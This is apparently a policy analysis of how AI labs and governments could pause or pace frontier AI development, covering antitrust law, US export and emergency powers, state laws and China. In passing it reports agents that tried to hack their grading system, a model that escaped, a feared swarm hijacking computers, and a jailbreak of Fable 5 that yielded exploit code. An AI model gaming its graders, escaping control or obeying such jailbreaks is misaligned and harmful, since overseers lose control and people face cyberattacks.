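To make a pause work, labs need firm commitments, a duty to notify each other, inspections and penalties for cheating, but each of these makes the pause look illegal because it helps a prosecutor prove that an agreement exists. Labs that decide separately to stop are much safer legally, but each stops without knowing what its rivals will do, and such unilateral moves have often failed to draw others in.

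Even a public offer carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, because its chief executive used a call with analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war. Anthropic's June offer was about safety and contained no terms, so a case against the company seems unlikely. A detailed list of the models that each rival should scrap would worry lawyers more, but such a list made Hughes's offer convincing.

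### The proposed waiver

Amodei wants the government to give labs legal cover for some kinds of coordination. It could do this in several ways.

The Justice Department and the FTC could publish guidance on when they would tolerate a safety pause. They have already opened an inquiry into their rules on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked for protection for AI safety work. Guidance would be fairly quick to issue, but it wouldn't stop a state or a customer from suing.

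The president could also sponsor an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust suits if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But Congress meant the act to help the country produce things for its defence, so an agreement to produce less would be an unusual use of it.

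Congress could remove the problem by ordering labs to stop when a model crosses a danger threshold, since labs wouldn't be conspiring by obeying the law. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Suspicion is reasonable, because companies that jointly slow down can spend less on research and charge more for existing products, and a cartel would also claim to be protecting the public. A narrow waiver would deal with much of this problem. It could cover only the decision to stop and restart training, prohibit any discussion of prices or customers, and expire after a year. A lab that mainly wanted a safer industry would have little reason to refuse those terms.

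### What lab staff asked for

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 lab employees in July, asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown. It did not ask the employees' own companies to stop first. The biologists who signed Paul Berg's letter in 1974 were giving up experiments of their own, a much greater sacrifice than the lab employees proposed for themselves.

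On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had spent three years working on pretraining at the two companies. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced his post, which by then had 172 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes mass extinction this decade at more than 10%, according to *AI三大死敌罕见联手* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after Coxon resigned. Amodei had been worried for months, so the resignation probably affected the essay's timing more than its argument.

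### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

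Under the plan, each lab would first match Anthropic's promise of employee-like access for outside evaluators. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Amodei described a ladder of possible agreements for this last step. Narrow bans, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, are near the bottom. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is higher up, and a full pause is at the top. Countries could begin with an agreement that requires them to give up almost nothing, then move up the ladder if it works.

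It is less clear that weaker agreements would make stronger ones easier to reach. Inspectors could check a ban on help with biological weapons largely by testing finished models. To check a pause, they would have to know what is running inside a rival's data centres, and enforcing the ban would not have taught them how to find out. A speed limit would be better practice, because inspectors would have to see when a lab finished a model and what it then used the model for.

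Altman replied on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote, "Dario is right", according to *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026). Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz reported. But it was unclear how far they would accept new limits, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development* (2026). None of the labs had said how much it would slow down.

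### The November delay

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei explained that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining was meant to give it time to protect its next models' parameters from theft and improve their alignment. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the delay could use up half of Anthropic's lead.

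The delay may set Anthropic back less than it seems to, because the company can still improve its existing models. The change in staffing is stronger evidence that the company is serious. It had already moved dozens of technical employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leaders. A company that only wanted good publicity would probably have kept these people in their old roles.

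Amodei also proposed a federal law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists its five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Labs would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. States could pass stricter laws in most areas. A lab that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

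The speed limit is the part closest to a pause. How much it would slow a lab depends on the length of the wait, which is 14 days at Anthropic and would be 60 to 90 under Amodei's law. Suppose a lab takes *T* days to build each generation with the help of the last one, and then has to wait *w* days before it can start on the next. Each generation now takes *T* + *w* days, so progress falls to *T*/(*T* + *w*) of its former speed:

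| Time to build a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 10% slower | 33% slower | 43% slower |
| 30 days | 32% slower | 67% slower | 75% slower |

The building times are examples, and the true effect would be smaller because the previous model stays in use. But the table shows why Amodei prefers a waiting period to a fixed delay. The wait has little effect while progress is slow and more as AI gets faster at building AI. If a lab could build a new generation overnight, a 90-day wait would still limit it to about four a year. A 14-day wait would barely limit the lab, since it would allow 26 a year.

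### Did any rival slow down?

OpenAI did copy Anthropic on access for evaluators, but it is much harder to find a lab that slowed its development because Anthropic had.

OpenAI had its own reasons for stopping. Its September delay in training came after one of its models had escaped, and late that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The decision came about two weeks after Amodei's essay, and the mood following the essay may have made it easier, but OpenAI would have had good reason to hold the model back anyway. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

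These decisions are encouraging because they show that a leading lab will sometimes give up a release when its own tests go badly, which is the second step of the coordinated pausing scheme. But the third step, in which the other labs stop too, didn't happen.

Google DeepMind seemed to be going in the opposite direction. Constantin reported that on 29 November, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. By 6 December, no rival appeared to have matched the six-week delay or the 14-day wait. A week is too short to conclude much, especially since a lab might delay a training run without telling anyone.

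Amodei thinks good examples do spread between labs, partly through recruiting. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. After a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but doubts the larger strategy, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its rivals, and staying there also pushes them to race. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate, so rivals that copied them would still be unsafe.

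Recruitment also encourages some practices more than others. A researcher may choose Anthropic because it lets in outside evaluators, but fewer ambitious researchers will choose a lab because it has stopped training new models.

### Who writes the rules and who checks them

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a few large labs writing the rules for everyone. Amodei's second step is open to this objection because the leading companies would set the limits. They could choose tests that their own models pass, or audits that only a rich company can afford. Gomez also has an interest, because Cohere competes with those labs. A regulator could set the rules instead, though the labs would surely lobby it.

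Relying on evaluators raises a similar problem. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine Anthropic. Anthropic invited METR in, and without a law it could presumably ask METR to leave.

Evaluators can help with a pause even without legal powers. A rival deciding whether to stop mainly wants to know whether Anthropic has really stopped, and METR could tell it. But the rival has to trust METR to report bad news about Anthropic, even though METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to do its work. Evaluators would be more believable if a government or a common fund paid them, every lab had to let them in, and they could publish their findings without a lab's permission.

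### Shareholders

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that companies can restrain themselves. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Anthropic went public in November, less than two weeks before the second essay.

OpenAI, by contrast, pushed its share offering into 2027, according to *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026). Altman had earlier told *Fortune* that the company might not go public in 2026 because of the safety situation. The delay means he will not have public shareholders to answer to for now, but OpenAI still has private investors who paid for growth.

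A stock market listing makes a long pause harder. Anthropic pays staff partly in shares and may need to sell more of them to pay for compute, so a falling share price would hurt the company even if no shareholder could overrule Amodei. Anthropic has some legal protection because it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit.

So far investors have not punished Anthropic. Its shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before the second essay, and they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day it came out, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the price may have risen for other reasons. If the essay did cause the rise, investors may value a careful company, or they may expect a legal speed limit to protect a leader from its competitors, which is what critics of an antitrust waiver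 fear.

Alaga and Schuett consider pressure from investors a surmountable problem, because investors would have less reason to object if every lab paused and they couldn't move their money to one that hadn't. That seems right once a pause has begun, but the first lab to pause would still face this pressure, because its shareholders could sell and buy shares in Google the same day.

### How much power do employees have?

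Researchers are harder to replace than investors. If the 1,200 people who signed the July statement refused to work on more capable models, several competing labs would have to slow down at once, which their chief executives can't easily agree to do. But most of the signatories have well-paid jobs and shares to lose, and many probably believe that their own lab is more careful than whichever one would get ahead if theirs slowed down.

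Employees' power to hold up a lab by refusing to work may not last. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. As models do more of the work, a lab will need fewer people and can carry on more easily without those who object, so employees who think they may one day have to refuse should organise soon.

### Amodei's condition

On 6 December Amodei said that the United States should pause only if China does. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports that he thought a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that such an agreement would last. He preferred broader measures to slow AI down, including national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation, which is training a model on a better model's outputs.

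This is a little more open to a pause than the second essay, in which he had rejected one six days earlier. The condition is also harder to meet than the one in Anthropic's June paper, which required other developers near the frontier to stop but required no promise from a government.

Anthropic can't meet this condition itself. It could propose to DeepSeek and Alibaba that they all stop together, but the Chinese labs would need Beijing's consent, and Anthropic would need approval from its lawyers. Some of the measures Amodei prefers, such as export controls and limits on distillation, would also make the Chinese labs less inclined to agree, because these measures are aimed largely at them. For a pause on his terms, the American government would have to make the offer.

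## What the United States government could order

An American offer to pause would be worth little if the government couldn't make American labs stop. In June 2026 it used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in a single evening. It is much less clear whether it could also order a lab to stop training.

### Why the labs are within reach

A government has authority over the companies, people and machines on its own territory. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta are American companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an order to its American parent would bind it too. The main labs outside American authority are Chinese. About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. A lab couldn't easily escape an order by moving abroad, because it would need its chips there and the government could block their export.

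But a president would need a law authorizing an order to halt AI development. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that no law allowed this, and Truman gave the mills back. Just Security, a law and policy journal, predicted that courts would immediately block any compulsory licensing of AI models not authorized by law.

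### The June 2026 withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting security holes that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The White House began planning a review system for such models, which some officials likened to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. The May draft of an executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it was due, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Twelve days later Trump signed a weaker version, Lawfare reported.

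That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dates from 2 June. It directs the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. The order calls this a voluntary framework, and one clause says it can't be read as authorizing a compulsory licence.

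Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable that bypassed those safeguards. With it, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account of what followed and that of Sacks, who says the administration asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

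On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains.

Sacks said the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later repeated the demonstration, every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the test is easy to repeat, and the government never published evidence against the result. Still, Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had little reason to invent a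 problem.

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable's users regained access on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had built a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and that investors would not have liked the government being able to turn off the company's products at will.

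On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, without needing a letter. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration would approve customers case by case. OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on about 8 July.

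### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The commerce secretary can send one in an afternoon, and the requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. The department had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never before on an AI model.

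The letter's legality is doubtful, for reasons discussed in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights (its parameters) or code. The Commerce Department itself had said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

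The department could answer that foreign labs can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, as Anthropic often complains. But the rules don't treat handing over a finished program as a release of this kind, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality.

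In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House therefore seems to believe that current law does not cover such use.

No judge ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had lost access, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A future challenger would have a good argument but would face judges who usually defer to the executive on exports. Cremean (2026) expects courts to uphold such decisions, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the law courts usually use to review agency decisions. Even a successful challenge might take months, and a short pause could be over by then.

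The Commerce Department could probably stop every American lab's newest release immediately by sending each lab a letter. Anthropic complained in June that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Someone who wanted to pause releases could propose doing exactly that.

### The "de facto" licensing system

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents labs from sharing models with other governments. Such sharing matters for a coordinated pause because foreign evaluators would need access to American models to confirm that labs were keeping their commitments.

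Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, arguing that no single step created it, but that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and knew what a request from the government meant. Conner also makes this case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached the same conclusion by the end of June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

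The label seems fair, although an ordinary licence comes with published criteria and a way to appeal. Without them, a president can reward friends and punish enemies. Conner worries that one political party could get a new model before an election while the other could not. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the rules (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November the administration was still refusing to release them, according to The Information.

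Secrecy would cause a further problem in a pause. A lab deciding whether to stop wants to know that its rivals have received the same order, and it can't know this if the orders are confidential letters.

### Why stopping a release isn't stopping training

While Fable was off, Anthropic kept the model's weights, its data centres and its American staff. The order did not prevent it from training a successor, and it could have used the chips that normally served customers to do so. An 18-day ban on release may therefore cost a lab a lot of money without slowing its research.

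Export law can cover the release of a model because a release reaches foreigners, but American researchers who train a model in Texas and keep it there export nothing. The department could reach some of that development by treating the weights as controlled technology, which Rozenshtein considers the most natural use of export law. Labs would then need licences for foreign employees who handle the weights, except permanent residents. That could slow a lab considerably, since many leading researchers are foreigners. But it would also keep some of the best safety researchers from their work, and it would slow labs less as AI systems took over more of the research.

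A government would also find a ban on training harder to enforce. Anyone with an account can see that Fable is no longer available, whereas officials would need inspectors or computer records to confirm that a lab had stopped training. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order took a step towards such monitoring by requiring labs to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, about a fifth of what Grok 4 later used. Trump cancelled the order in 2025.

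No order can recall open-weight models once developers have published them, so a pause on these models has to begin before release, and preferably before training. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president decides alone and can act within days.

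The government could use the act to cut a lab off from foreign customers, investors or data centres. Foreign funds own shares in some labs, but a court would probably reject the argument that this gives them an interest in nearly everything those labs do and so lets the government use the act more broadly. The act also exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

The Supreme Court has recently made such arguments harder. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it ruled by six votes to three that the act doesn't let the president impose tariffs, although it does let him "regulate" imports. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains that six justices agreed about the text but disagreed about the *major questions doctrine*. *What Makes a Question "Major"?* (Lim, 2026) defines this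 doctrine as requiring clear permission from Congress before the executive claims a power of vast economic and political significance. Halting an industry on which about 40% of the stock market depends would surely have that significance. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) thinks the decision could limit presidents well beyond trade.

### The Defense Production Act

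The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to covering AI training. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from a legal research institute, reviews the act's provisions.

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the government can make a company fill government orders before private ones. It can also "allocate" materials, services and facilities for national defence. LawAI suggests two ways to turn these powers into a partial licensing system. The government could allocate chips only to labs that met its safety conditions, or it could order the other labs to prioritise other work over developing dangerous models.

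There is a simpler version. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so the government could place a priority order with their cloud companies for the same chips and use them for something else, such as research on AI safety. The act protects a supplier from lawsuits by the customers it lets down. But the government would have to pay. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at an assumed $2 an hour each, renting them for a year would cost

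1.7 million × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $30 billion.

That is more than the federal government spent on all AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. A three-month pause at one lab would cost about $7 billion, which the government could afford if Congress provided the money.

No president has used the act's allocation power since the Cold War. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that it doesn't clearly let the president even demand to inspect a lab's model. If they are right, it is a weak basis for ordering a lab to pause development. LawAI considers it legally dubious to claim that the act covers only production and not restrictions. Both could be right, since the act might permit some restrictions but not a pause. The major questions doctrine would favour the labs either way.

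The act's main use in a pause may be the antitrust protection it gives to voluntary agreements. LawAI mentions agreements to pause or to limit the growth of training runs. Most of the act needs regular renewal, and in 2019 Congress renewed it only until September 2025, so its compulsory powers depend on later extensions. The section on voluntary agreements is permanent. A president could use that section to give antitrust protection to labs that agree to pause, but not to force other labs to join.

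### Procurement

The government can also refuse to buy from a developer. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. On 6 June a memorandum gave officials power to end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

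An agency can cancel a contract quickly, and the supplier can then sue, as Anthropic did. But losing a contract doesn't stop a lab from training models. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, about three months after the designation. If the designation, the Pentagon's most hostile measure, did so little damage, a threat to stop buying would hardly persuade a frontier lab to pause.

Procurement could have more effect if every federal contract, including those with cloud companies, required the seller to observe a pause and refuse to host anyone who breaks it. This would put pressure on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell to the government and own much of the labs' compute. But they earn far more from AI than from federal agencies, so some of them might give up the contracts.

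### A new statute

Congress could stop training directly. A law could forbid training runs above a certain size, require labs to admit inspectors and punish executives who disobeyed. Congress has imposed similar controls on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the sole owner of material for nuclear bombs and reactors, and private companies couldn't own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954.

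Congress could also make the halt conditional on what other countries do. In 1890 it passed a tariff law that required the president to reimpose certain duties if he found that other countries were treating American goods unfairly. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Field v. Clark* in 1892. A similar law could halt American labs on the day the president certified that China had halted its own, and lift the halt if China resumed. This would put an offer like Hughes's of 1921 into a statute, where Beijing could read the terms.

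Courts would have fewer reasons to object to a pause ordered by Congress, because the major questions doctrine requires only a clear instruction from Congress. Investors might demand compensation for chips they couldn't use. But in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment, and a pause of a year or two seems fairly similar.

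Free speech challenges are a bigger risk for limits on publishing models than for limits on training. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and advises Congress to write any licensing law as if they were. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left little room to regulate open-weight models. A limit on how much compute a lab may use is easier to defend because it applies regardless of what the model outputs.

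The difficulty is passing the law. A bill usually needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate and then the president's signature. This can take years, but in 2008 Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. An AI disaster could produce a similar rush, and if someone had already drafted a sensible bill, Congress would be less likely to pass a bad one.

| Instrument | What it could stop | Who decides | Speed | Main weakness in court |
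|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control law | Releases, and some foreign researchers' work | Commerce secretary | Hours | Using a model may not be an export |
| Emergency economic powers | Dealings with foreign customers and investors | President | Days | The 2026 tariff ruling |
| Defense Production Act | Training, by diverting compute | President, through agencies | Perhaps weeks | Nobody has used it this way |
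| Procurement | Only the government's own purchases | Agencies | Days to months | Claims of retaliation |
| New statute | Training, releases and data centres | Congress and president | Weeks in a crisis, usually years | Free speech, compensation |

### Bills in Congress

The bills of 2026 mostly address something narrower than a pause. The Center for American Progress describes two of them, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address dangerous models and the president's unchecked power over them. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily if the executive discloses its reasons, courts can review them and Congress can overrule the decision. That would give orders like June's a stronger legal basis, but the government would still be restricting one finished model at a time.

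The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would make the government more accountable for its secret framework, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Pillsbury, a law firm, reported that a bipartisan draft from early June would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws. Amodei's proposed speed limit would go further than any of these. Senator Bernie Sanders's compulsory pause and the proposed ban on AI data centres would go further still.

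Congress was also moving faster on the chip controls in its defence bill than on rules for domestic AI models. Members of both parties could support those controls without slowing any American company's research. A pause would be much harder for them to support because it would slow that research.

### Could a judge start a pause?

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They brought the suit under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity as evidence.

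An injunction would simultaneously bind the five American developers with the most compute. But the nonprofits are unlikely to win one. California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property, and most of the harm the nonprofits fear has not happened yet. A judge would also hesitate to halt a huge industry under a law more often used against misleading advertisements, and would probably think Congress should decide.

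Even so, the case could help in smaller ways. If it gets far enough, the labs may have to hand over internal documents about the risks. The labs could also settle by promising a judge that they would all slow down on the same terms, which would be one way to act on what their chief executives say. Since they are competitors, they would still need to persuade the antitrust authorities to allow the agreement.

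### What the states can do

Three large states have laws on frontier AI, and none gives officials a general power to halt training.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier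 AI* (2026).

These laws could help carry out a pause that someone else had ordered. A 72-hour incident report might trigger the pause, and an auditor who already knew a lab could check that it had stopped. A state could try to go further and ban large training runs, but labs would run them in another state, and the federal government might override the ban. The Justice Department has already joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

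California has the most influence of any state, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. It could forbid companies that do business in the state from training models above a set limit anywhere. The labs would certainly challenge this in court, and the governor would have to accept the risk of losing them and the taxes they pay.

### What the administration says

The administration opposed a pause throughout the autumn, though its tone changed. On 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause." His view matters more than a treasury secretary's usually would because Trump's June order made the Treasury one of the departments that designed the framework for frontier models.

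On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

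These remarks can be reconciled, because the administration dislikes general rules but is willing to intervene in particular companies, a habit that Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy". A statute is therefore unlikely while Trump opposes it, but one person could change the policy quickly, as happened between 2 and 12 June.

A pause that China also observed would satisfy Trump's condition, at least on paper. Bessent's remark is harder to reconcile with such a pause, but a treasury secretary doesn't make the final decision.

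### What voters want

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of American adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* said in June that the administration's approach put it at odds with most of the country.

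These polls suggest that a president who ordered a halt would start with a sympathetic public, which is unusual for a measure that might cause a stock market crash. That sympathy might fade if the market did crash. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may also still oppose a pause, particularly if a pollster mentions China or the value of their pension, and the polls don't measure how many people would change their vote over the issue.

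### How Washington does on the four tests

The United States government has more authority over frontier developers than any other government. It can stop releases now, though courts may or may not accept its legal argument. To stop training against a lab's will, it would almost certainly need a new law. It might still get quite far without one, because OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after only a request. A president who phoned five chief executives, several of whom already say they want to slow down, could probably get them to delay their next training runs for a few weeks, but holding them to a year's delay would be much harder.

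The United States government also has the most leverage over other actors, mostly because it can offer or refuse them chips. It could also bargain with a halt by the American labs, which China wants. But its orders have no direct force in China.

The United States government has good tools for verifying a pause at home but has done little to make its findings believable abroad. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, already examines the labs' models, and the National Security Agency has its own classified tests. A foreign government would have no reason to trust a secret testing framework, however, and neither body would detect a hidden training run by testing finished models.

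Washington would struggle most to make a pause last. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rules, then dropped Biden's controls on model weights, and his own ban on Fable lasted 18 days. Each change needed only an executive decision. A pause that rested on Trump's word would be just as easy to end, and any promise to pause for more than about two years would have to survive the presidential election of November 2028. A statute would be harder to undo, because a president who wanted to end the pause would need Congress to repeal it, unless the law allowed the president to end the pause alone.

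## What China's government could order, and whether it would join

President Xi Jinping wouldn't need a new law to halt AI development in China, and he doesn't face a popular election. Chinese courts don't strike down national policy, and the Communist Party has members and committees inside the large technology companies. It is much less clear whether anyone in his government could tell him that a model had become dangerous, or whether he would want to halt development.

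### Stopping releases

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates what appears on the Chinese internet, including AI. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the primary clearance mechanism for such services. For the assessment, the company puts together at least 2,000 test questions and shows that its model refuses at least 95% of those it shouldn't answer. The questions are mostly about forbidden content, such as calls for subversion, so a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could still pass.

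The CAC could pause releases by not registering any more models. Chinese regulators did something similar with video games from July 2021 to April 2022, when they approved no new games but never formally announced a freeze. Companies kept selling their existing games, much as labs could keep selling existing models.

But the 2023 rules exempt developers that don't offer their technology to the public in China. A lab can train a model and use it for its own research without registering anything.

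### Stopping training

China has no legal limit on the size of a training run, but the government has other ways to stop one. It can pressure the people who run the companies. In November 2020 regulators halted a share sale worth about $35 billion by Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators a few days earlier. The state also owns 1% of important subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board.

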